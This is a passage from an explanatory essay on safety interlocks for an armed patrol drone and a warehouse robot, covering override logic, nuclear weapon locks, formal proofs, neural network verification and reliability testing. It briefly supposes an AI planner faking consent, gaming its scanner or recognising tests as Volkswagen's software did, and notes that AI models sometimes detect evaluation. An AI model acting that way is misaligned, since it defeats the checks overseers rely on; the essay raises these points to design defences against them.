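The closest published weapon design is the "ethical governor", which roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team developed with US Army funding. It sits between an armed robot's planner and its weapons and checks every lethal action the planner proposes, first against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders. If any prohibition applies, the weapon stays off. Otherwise, the governor looks for an order that requires the attack, because permission alone isn't enough. If it finds one, it chooses the weapon and firing position that should do the least harm to civilians.

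This structure resembles a shield, and the value of the target can't outweigh a prohibition. One sample rule forbids the robot from attacking a target it has identified if the target is close to a cultural landmark. Such rules are easy to check, but the facts they rely on are much harder to check because they come from the robot's own sensors and software. Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes robots will one day distinguish targets accurately. If the patrol drone used a governor in place of an operator and mistook a drainpipe for a machine gun, the system would fire at a trader even though every rule worked as designed.

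Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, added a way for humans to overrule the governor. One part lets a single operator stop the system from firing, immediately and without explanation. Arkin described it to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". The other part lets humans order a shot that the governor has forbidden, but it requires separate coded messages from two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must read and tick off each rule the shot would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

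The stricter treatment of orders to fire makes sense, since a mistaken refusal and a mistaken shot are usually not equally bad. But the logic in the published design has a flaw. It combines the governor's verdict with the operator's override through an "exclusive or", which gives permission when exactly one of the two is true:

permit = governor XOR override

Suppose the governor allows a shot and the operator sets the override to stop it. Both are true, so the gun is off. A moment later the governor notices a civilian and withdraws its own permission. Now only the override is true, and the gun is on. The operator's command to stop has become a command to fire. The two-key procedure might catch this in practice, but it is safer to exclude it in the logic:

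permit = not stop AND (governor OR (key 1 AND key 2))

A stop now always wins. Arkin and colleagues also suggest a simpler solution, which is to leave out the order to fire altogether so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". The formula then shrinks to:

permit = not stop AND governor

The argument for keeping the override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and accept the guilt. Arkin and colleagues conclude that only humans should make that decision. A governor can also be wrong, for instance if it mistakes a tank for a school bus. But any override that lets two officers correct such a mistake would also let two officers commit a crime. The feasibility experiment by Arkin and colleagues doesn't help settle whether to keep the override, because it tested only whether the software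 correctly told a user the rules for two missions.

### Who holds the key

The most developed example of an interlock with an authorised override is the permissive action link, a device that blocks the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon until someone enters a prescribed code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, partly because of weapons it had stationed with allies. American inspectors in Europe had found armed aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit and a lone American sentry on the runway. The sentry at a German airfield told inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead.

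Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, but the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. The lock's protection also depends on how well people guard its code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force once set the codes in its missile silos to eight zeros, though the Air Force disputes this. A rival who inspected the lock but didn't know the code would have had no way to tell that it was all zeros.

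The current handbook chapter, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, names the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. The locks stop thieves and disobedient officers from using the weapons, but they don't restrain the president. The patrol drone's consent key has the same limitation. It can stop the planner or an unauthorized operator from firing, but not the drone's owner, which can issue as many keys as it likes. A rival might feel safer if it held one of the keys, but no army would buy a weapon that its enemy could disable.

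If twenty vehicles attack the base, the owner may want a mode in which the drone fires without consent. The designers could sensibly guard against a rash officer by requiring two keys for that mode, limiting it to ten minutes and recording its use. But under the capability-based definition from Geneva, a drone with such a mode would probably count as an autonomous weapon even if nobody ever turned it on. To avoid that classification, the owner would have to omit the mode and accept that the drone will sometimes fire too slowly.

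### "Always" and "never"

The "always/never rule" for American nuclear weapons requires that a weapon always work when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense sets numerical limits for the "never" half. In normal conditions, the chance of a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

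Engineers meet these limits by sealing the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that blocks electricity. Gateways called stronglinks let the proper signals through. Each responds only to one pattern of long and short pulses and locks up if it receives a wrong one. A weapon typically has two stronglinks with different patterns, one for a human's order and the other for the motion of the weapon in flight. Components called weaklinks, which the weapon needs to detonate, break in a fire before the stronglinks do.

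The pattern that signals a human order must not be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The patrol drone needs the same rule, because the planner might find a way to send a valid consent message stored in the drone's memory. The engineers chose the weapon's patterns so that lightning or static electricity would be very unlikely to reproduce them. But a planner that searches for ways to fire could reproduce a pattern that such accidents would not, so the drone's consent messages need cryptographic protection as well as an unusual pattern.

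The "always" and "never" requirements conflict because adding a lock makes accidental use less likely but also makes the weapon more likely to fail when it is needed. Suppose each of two independent locks opens by mistake in one of every thousand accidents. Both will open by mistake in one of every million. But if each also fails to open for 1 per cent of genuine orders, the weapon will fail to work for almost 2 per cent of them. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes an American military instruction that also requires end-to-end tests of whether crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

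Governments have often loosened control of their weapons for fear of being unable to fire them. President Eisenhower authorised several commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, in case they had no time to call him. The US Navy long relied on crew procedures instead of permissive action links on its submarines, which can be hard to reach by radio. War on the Rocks argues that no system can reconcile the flexibility a war demands with the tight control that prevents unauthorised launches. The patrol drone's owner faces the same choice when an enemy jams the radio. If the interlock blocks firing whenever no authorisation arrives, the base loses the drone's gun when it needs it most, and a competent enemy will know that jamming has this effect.

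### When stopping is dangerous

So far the safe response to doubt has mostly been to stop. That is usually right for the warehouse robot, although it depends on how the robot stops. If its arm has pinned someone against a shelf, locking the joints will keep that person pinned. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Aircraft can't stop in flight, so their backup system has to keep them flying. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. An automatic system predicts such a crash, levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up, overriding any other control inputs. It has to act without a pilot's request because an unconscious pilot can't make one, though this might annoy a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

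If a ship's defences do not fire at an incoming missile because the operator's link has failed, the crew may die. Designers of such systems therefore have a reason to prefer firing in some cases of doubt, but that choice gives up the simplest property an interlock can have, that any broken wire leaves the weapon off.

The patrol drone can keep that property for its gun because its engine is on a separate circuit. The interlock should cut power only to the gun, because cutting power to the engine too would make the armed drone fall on anyone below.

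## Proving that the interlock holds

Engineers can test an interlock a million times and still miss a sequence of events that defeats it. A formal proof covers every sequence, but only in a mathematical model of the machine. The engineers describe how the machine and its surroundings can behave, state a property that should always hold, and list the assumptions under which the model matches reality. Then they show, by search or deduction, that no behavior the model allows violates the property.

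### Searching every state

A search works if the model has a manageable number of states. The patrol drone's interlock might store the age of the latest consent in whole seconds, from 0 to 10, or that there is none. It might also store whether an abort is in force and whether the radio link is working. That makes 12 × 2 × 2, or 48 states. A program called a model checker starts from the state the drone is in when it is switched on and follows every event that could come next, such as a new consent message, a tick of the clock or a lost link. It does the same from each new state until there are none left. If it reaches a state where the permit signal is on without fresh consent, it prints the events that led there.

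A search like this would have found the flaw in Arkin's published override logic. A tester who used the override to stop an approved shot would have seen that the gun was disabled, and might have moved on to the next test. A model checker would also have checked the case where the governor then withdraws its approval.

Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so adding thirty would turn 48 states into more than 50 billion. Model checkers can often treat many similar states as one, but this growth is still another reason to keep the interlock small and the planner out of it.

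### A proof for the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers need deduction instead. Suppose the robot approaches a person who is standing still. Its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second. Up to 0.2 seconds may pass between the last scan that showed enough room and the moment the brakes take hold. The robot's stopping distance is then:

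vt + v²/(2b) = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 metres

Here v is the speed, t is the delay and b is the braking. The interlock keeps the permit signal on only while the scanner measures a gap of more than 0.75 metres.

To prove that the robot never touches the person, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the model can make false. With d as the gap, this one works:

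d > v²/(2b)

It means that the robot could still stop in time if the brakes took hold now. The proof has three cases:

1. At the start, the robot is standing still some distance from the person. Its speed is zero, so the condition holds.
2. While the motors have power, the last scan showed a gap of more than 0.75 metres. The robot covers at most 0.30 metres in the next 0.2 seconds, which leaves more than the 0.45 metres it needs for braking.
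3. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance v²/(2b) shrinks at exactly the same rate, so the gap stays larger.

The braking distance is never negative, so the gap never reaches zero. This proof covers every starting distance, every speed up to the limit and every command the planner could give, which no number of test runs could do.

Now suppose the floor is wet from mopping, so the brakes slow the robot by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance becomes 0.30 + 0.75, or 1.05 metres. If the scanner measures a gap of 0.76 metres, the interlock leaves the power on, as designed. When the brakes take hold, 0.46 metres remain, and the robot hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second. The mathematics is still correct, but the proof assumes stronger braking than the robot now has. A buyer who read only "mathematically proven to avoid collisions"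 in the brochure would not know that this depended on a dry floor.

The engineers could repeat the proof with the weaker braking. The robot would then stop whenever someone was within 1.05 metres, which might make it useless in a narrow aisle and tempt the staff to disable the interlock. To cover people who walk towards the robot, the engineers would also have to assume a walking speed and make the robot stop at an even greater distance.

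### Checking that the model still fits

KeYmaera X, a proof program developed at Carnegie Mellon University, handles machines of this kind, in which a computer makes decisions while physical quantities change continuously. Engineers write the controller's choices and the equations of motion in the same notation, and a small core of the program checks every step of the proof. Engineers can leave v, t and b as variables instead of giving them values, so one proof covers a range of robots and floors.

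A companion method, ModelPlex, addresses the wet-floor problem. It derives a monitor from the model, and a proof that the safety result applies to the real machine as long as its measurements pass the monitor's checks. In the model, the robot slows by at least 0.25 metres per second in the first tenth of a second after the brakes take hold. On the wet floor it slows by only 0.15, so the monitor can detect that the model no longer fits.

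But by then the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the warning comes too late for the person in front of it. The warning can still protect the next person if the robot responds by lowering its top speed. At 1.2 metres per second, it would need 0.72 metres to stop on the wet floor, so the original 0.75-metre rule would be safe again. Designers could also have the robot test its brakes before it enters each aisle.

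Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used the same kind of proof to examine ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. The version they studied advises pilots to climb or descend, using a table computed in advance. The researchers proved which advice is safe in which situations, given assumptions about how quickly and how hard the pilot responds. They then compared the table with their theorem and found situations where the two conflicted. In those situations the proof gives no assurance of safety, though the aircraft won't necessarily collide. The table is far too large to check with flight tests, so the conflicts help developers find the parts that need examining.

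### Seven thousand lines of code

The robot's proof treats the interlock as a formula, but a real interlock is often a program, and it may share a computer with the planner. A bug in the kernel, the part of the operating system that keeps programs apart, may let the planner access the interlock's memory.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that its C code always behaves as its specification requires. Further proofs cover its machine code, the enforcement of access rights, and the flow of information between programs. If the patrol drone ran its planner and interlock in separate compartments under such a kernel, these proofs would rule out the planner faking consent by writing a false message into the interlock's memory. They would not cover the interlock's own program, so the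 kernel would not stop that program from accepting expired messages.

Verifying seL4 took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. About 12 of these went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest went into tools that later projects could reuse.

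Twelve person-years for 7,500 lines is 625 lines per person-year. At that rate, one engineer could verify a 500-line interlock in under ten months, but a planner with five million lines would take 8,000 person-years. The comparison is crude because difficulty isn't proportional to length, and nobody has a complete specification of what a planner should do.

AI may make formal verification less expensive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, predicts that coding agents will make it practical for software that was previously too expensive to verify. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to theorem proving on seL4. A separate program checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to read the property it proved, because an AI could easily prove that the gun never fires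 without consent if it had defined "consent" to include silence.

Some evidence suggests that verified software has fewer bugs in practice. The seL4 project quotes a group that tested C compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. The group spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and found none of the middle-stage errors it had found in every other compiler it tested. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, partly because its proof assumes that some of the code is correct.

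### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used seL4 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its designers had protected the original version against accidents but not attackers, and in 2013 professional hackers working for DARPA broke into it so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or flown it anywhere they liked.

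The programme's engineers tried their methods on a small quadcopter, then rebuilt the helicopter's software. They specified which components were allowed to communicate, used seL4 to enforce those limits, and generated the final system automatically from the specification. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, and flew its course without the safety pilot touching the controls.

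During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the helicopter's mission computer. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the malware got into some of the helicopter's systems but couldn't make it unsafe to fly. DARPA describes a final attack with two test pilots on board and says the team trusted the verified software enough to risk their lives.

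The engineers had not proved the whole helicopter correct, and the attackers did get into parts of it. The aircraft stayed safe because a compromised camera had no path to the flight controls. The patrol drone needs the same separation between its planner and its gun. But surviving one group of attackers does not prove that the aircraft is secure, and DARPA had an interest in the programme's success. The trial also tested whether attackers could get past the owner's software, not whether the owner could replace it, which is what a rival state would worry about.

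### Proofs about neural networks

Modern machines often use neural networks for planning and image recognition. A network turns a list of input numbers into output numbers by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple operation at each artificial neuron. A proof about a network has to show that every input in a given range leads to an acceptable output.

Suppose a tiny network chooses the warehouse robot's speed y from the gap x, both in metric units:

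y = r(x) − r(x − 1)

The function r, commonly used in neural networks, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network therefore outputs a speed in metres per second equal to the gap in metres when the gap is at most 1 metre, and a speed of 1 metre per second when the gap is larger. The engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 metres per second when the gap is between 0 and 2 metres.

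The quick method is to find the limits of each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2. That limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The program then splits the range. For gaps up to 1 metre, the upper limit on y is 1. From 1 to 1.5 metres it is 1.5 − 0, and from 1.5 to 2 metres it is 2 − 0.5, which are both 1.5. These three calculations prove the property for every gap up to 2 metres. A large network may need millions of splits, and the program can run out of time.

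Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the best programs can take this approach. Each question in the competition consisted of a network, a range of inputs and a property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied with the type of network:

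| Network's task | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping simple control systems safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Telling aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
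| Recognising indoor objects as a camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying larger images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks belong to ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and others never finished. Three programs have now answered all 186 questions, each in less than two minutes. The control problems are even closer to what an interlock needs. Their networks include the equations of motion, and the programs had to check every state within set limits, not just small changes around a few examples. But those systems have only two to six variables.

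The table also shows that size alone doesn't determine difficulty, because much depends on the question. The indoor-object questions cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels in about seven millionths of a second. Proofs about image recognition typically establish that slight changes to one picture won't change its label. They can't establish that the patrol drone will never mistake a drainpipe for a machine gun, because nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show a machine gun. Engineers can state the dangerous situations exactly for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft.

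Slight changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it, or leave a verifier unable to prove that the network won't. One network in the competition's background tests classified 85 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 per cent that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255.

Programs that check networks also make mistakes. One entrant, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one, on a set of problems that its own team had designed to expose faulty verifiers. Another program, Act, reported proofs for all 200 questions about one kind of image network, while the winner proved only 123 of them. Nobody produced a counterexample, so Act received full marks. Act may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug, since ten of its other answers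 were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is an early sign of how AI may change this work. Two people built it in about two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It answered 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. One of its makers also helped organise the competition, though all entrants faced the same questions.

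Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the limit may count as a violation on one system but not on another. Engineers who rely on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic need to leave a margin larger than the rounding errors of the drone's chip.

These results suggest that a small network with a few physical inputs could be part of an interlock. They give little reason to think that a robot's whole planner, which may be a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, could be verified.

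### Why no checker can judge every program

Bigger computers will extend these limits, but they can't remove one of them. A perfect checker would take any program and correctly determine whether it will ever switch on the permit signal without consent. If such a checker existed, an engineer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then switches the signal on without consent if the answer is "never" and does nothing if the answer is "at some point". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker can't exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

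The argument strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a search of all its states would eventually end. But such a search is impractical because even one kilobyte can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different patterns, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, because undecidability means only that every checker fails on some programs. They can write the interlock with short loops that always end and a fixed amount of memory, so that a checker can analyze it. If the checker still can't find a proof, they can reject the program and write a simpler one. They will sometimes reject a safe program this way, but an interlock has a simple job, and there are many ways to write it.

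Automatic checkers for ordinary software work on the same basis. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition for such checkers, which also assessed separate programs that validate the checkers' evidence.

The limit matters more for anyone who wants to approve whatever an advanced AI proposes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for systems that act as gatekeepers for AI agents. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches the related result that no fixed set of rules can certify all safe behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough. It recommends that each decision come with its own proof, which the verifier only has to check.

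The warehouse robot's planner could do this by submitting each route with a calculation showing that the robot can stop in time at every point along it. The interlock would check the arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the route. The interlock would still have to get the person's position from its own scanner, because a valid calculation from a false position doesn't show that the robot can stop in time.

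### The debate over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a system come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. For the warehouse robot, these would be the equations of motion, the rule against touching people, and the proof.

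The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. If the floor is more slippery than the robot's proof assumes in one stop out of 10,000, and the scanner misses a person in another, the engineers can guarantee a collision risk of at most 2 in 10,000 per stop, provided nothing else can go wrong. They could lower that limit by improving the scanner but not by improving the proof.

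In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to work directly on threat modelling, working out what could go wrong and how. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal methods for decades. He is puzzled that leading advocates mostly dismiss these limits, and extremely sceptical that formal methods will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

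Supporters have answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and in comments on Dickson's essay. One commenter, a co-author of the proposal, accepts that the move to provably safe technology would be very hard and might involve loss of life. But he expects that within a decade society will face much more powerful adversaries, including AI systems that search for weaknesses, and that ordinary engineering standards won't be enough to stop them. He also expects AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. He thinks people should design systems from the start so that their safety can be proved.

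Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves the problem, but for the robot the new problem is easier to investigate. No test can settle whether the robot will ever hit anyone, but engineers can time its stops in wet and dry conditions to investigate whether its brakes always slow it by at least 2.5 metres per second every second. They still need threat modelling to think of testing in the wet and to find the crate that blocks the scanner, but threat modelling alone would be a poor way to find a bad sequence among millions of states.

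His objection is much stronger when the world model has to include people. To prove that an autonomous weapon will never attack unlawfully, someone would need a model of how civilians, soldiers and enemies behave in a war, and a formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody has either. A neural network could learn a world model from data, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model might also predict activity on a street correctly on 999 days out of 1,000 and be wrong on the day a market is held there.

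The case for proof is currently strong for small interlocks but weak for complete AI systems. Similarly, in computer security, *AI Security Priorities* expects formal verification to protect much of the vulnerable software but not to eliminate every risk.

### What a proof assumes

Engineers can sometimes replace an assumption with another proof. The seL4 team did this when it proved that the kernel's machine code matches its C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Other assumptions concern physical objects or human intentions, and only measurement, inspection or judgment can support them. A proof about either of the two machines would depend on the following:

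| Assumption | How it could fail in the warehouse robot | How it could fail in the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| The specification expresses what people need | The robot never touches anyone, but a crate falls off it onto someone | The operator consents to every shot without looking |
| The sensors and inputs are correct | A tall crate hides a person from the scanner | A slow clock makes old consent look fresh |
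| The physics matches the model | A wet floor weakens the braking | The gun keeps firing for longer than the model allows after losing power |
| The compiler translates the program correctly | The machine code drops the check on the gap | The machine code skips the check on withdrawn consent |
| The hardware works as described | The contacts of the power relay stick together | A damaged memory chip changes "no consent" to "consent" |
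| No path to the motors or gun is missing from the model | A maintenance switch powers the motors directly | A second wire reaches the firing circuit |

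## Testing and certifying the interlock

Engineers need to test real machines to support the physical assumptions behind the proof for the warehouse robot. But the permitted failure rates are so low that confirming them by counting failures could take centuries, so certifiers also rely on other evidence.

### What failure-free tests show

Suppose engineers push a dummy into the robot's path n times and the robot stops every time. If each trial has the same chance p of failing, and no trial affects another, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

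(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 stops without a failure, the engineers can claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent. The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, they need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years on one robot running continuously. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the engineers then repair the software, the count strictly speaking starts again at zero, because they are testing a new program.

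The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred stops on one dry floor with one dummy are poor evidence of how the interlock will work on a wet floor or near a crouching mechanic. A planner that scores higher when the scanner is blocked may also keep creating a situation the testers never tried.

### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applies this reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Its target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, a single computer would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 computers at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems usually cost too much to test more than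 ten.

Testing would still take too long if engineers extrapolated from the way a program usually becomes more reliable as they remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as the experimenters removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time for the last bug to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

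Several teams can also write the same program separately, with the system using the output that most versions agree on. Majority voting works well against worn-out hardware. For software, it yields a tiny failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Programmers on different teams may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way and make the same mistake.

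They found an exception in systems that receive one input a day, which could reach the target after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But they warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody also has to check whether each answer was right.

The patrol drone's consent logic may fit this exception. It receives few messages in a day, but a test bench could send it a thousand a second and check each response against the consent formula. Three million messages would take 50 minutes. If the logic handled them all correctly, engineers could claim fewer than one error per million messages, provided the test messages resembled real ones, including late, garbled and forged ones. The result would not cover the relay, the radio or the operator, and the error rate would not hold against an attacker who searches for the rare message that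 works.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding level. Its guidance nevertheless accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. This limit on testing is the main practical argument for formally proving the interlock's logic, because a proof doesn't depend on counting failures.

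### Fault injection, simulation and fleets

In fault injection, engineers cause component failures instead of waiting for them. They can hold a relay contact shut, disconnect the scanner, freeze the monitor's processor or change a bit in its memory, and then check that the permit signal disappears. Suppose a relay contact sticks once in 100,000 hours, and tests with 300 injected faults show that the interlock misses fewer than one in 100 such faults. That implies less than one dangerous failure of this type in ten million hours, and the tests take days. But engineers inject only the faults they have thought of. The Therac-25's analysts, who left software errors out of their analysis, would presumably not have injected any.

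Simulation covers far more situations than physical testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes simulators that run faster than real time and can test a system in trillions of scenarios. They can do this only by simplifying the world, while the most accurate tests cost too much to cover many situations. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers first run large batches of simplified simulations to find where performance starts to break down, then run physical tests there. If the physical results disagree with the simulation, the testers correct the simulation and repeat the batch.

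Simulating hard cases is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how often they will occur, because testers choose the cases for their difficulty. It also depends on somebody noticing what the simulation lacks.

Robots already at work supply the missing realism. A thousand warehouse robots working 16 hours a day accumulate three million hours in about six months, around real people and puddles. But hours in empty aisles hardly test the safety stop, and staff may not report near misses. If the manufacturer updates the safety software every month, each version gets only 480,000 hours, which at best supports a claim that the failure rate is below about six per million hours. The first customers' workers also bear the risk while the evidence builds up. The drone's owner would have much less useful evidence, since even a large fleet may rarely fire its guns, and an enemy will change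 tactics in response to what it sees.

### When software recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a machine behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to behave differently during emissions tests. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The software detected these tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

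The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars on American roads in 2013 with portable measuring equipment attached to the exhausts. The Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a Californian state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

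Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. American regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what its software did. The European Union has since added a road test to its laboratory test for new cars.

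The road measurements worked because the equipment measured the exhaust directly, without relying on the car computer's reports. The drivers also followed ordinary roads, so the software had no test schedule to recognise. The patrol drone's testers could similarly choose drones at random from operational units, test them at unannounced times and measure the voltage on the firing circuit with their own instruments. Surprise tests are harder for a weapon than for a car's exhaust, because testers can't run them on people, and a drone may be able to recognise a test range from its position.

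AI models now sometimes detect that someone is evaluating them, which raises the same doubt about a planner built on one.

Software that might cheat has much less information in an interlock for telling a test from combat. If the interlock receives only consent messages, aborts and the time, engineers can reproduce on a test bench exactly the inputs it would receive in combat. A dishonest programmer could still use the clock to make the interlock stop requiring consent after a certain date. Testers could set the clock forward, but they would detect this only if they tried a date that triggered it. Reading or formally verifying the interlock's few hundred lines of code would find such a condition more reliably.

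### How a robot's stop gets its rating

Certifiers avoid waiting 342 years by calculating failure rates. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function of a machine, such as stopping for a person, by performance level, from a to e. IEC 62061 grades them by safety integrity level, or SIL. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour:

| Performance level | Approximate SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing on one machine to show the upper limit |
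|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |

Suppose the warehouse robot has two relays, either of which can cut the power to its motors. Each sticks shut once in 100,000 hours on average, which the relay's manufacturer can establish by switching a large batch of relays until they wear out. The robot tests both relays every 24 hours. If the relays fail independently, a dangerous failure requires the second to stick before the daily test finds the first:

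(10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour

That looks better than level e, but an overheated cabinet or a bad batch could make both relays stick at once. If 2 per cent of relay failures have such a shared cause, they add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, failures per hour. This is more than 80 times the first figure, and it puts the pair at level d. The result depends most on the 2 per cent, which is among the least certain numbers in the calculation because engineers usually estimate it from a checklist of precautions.

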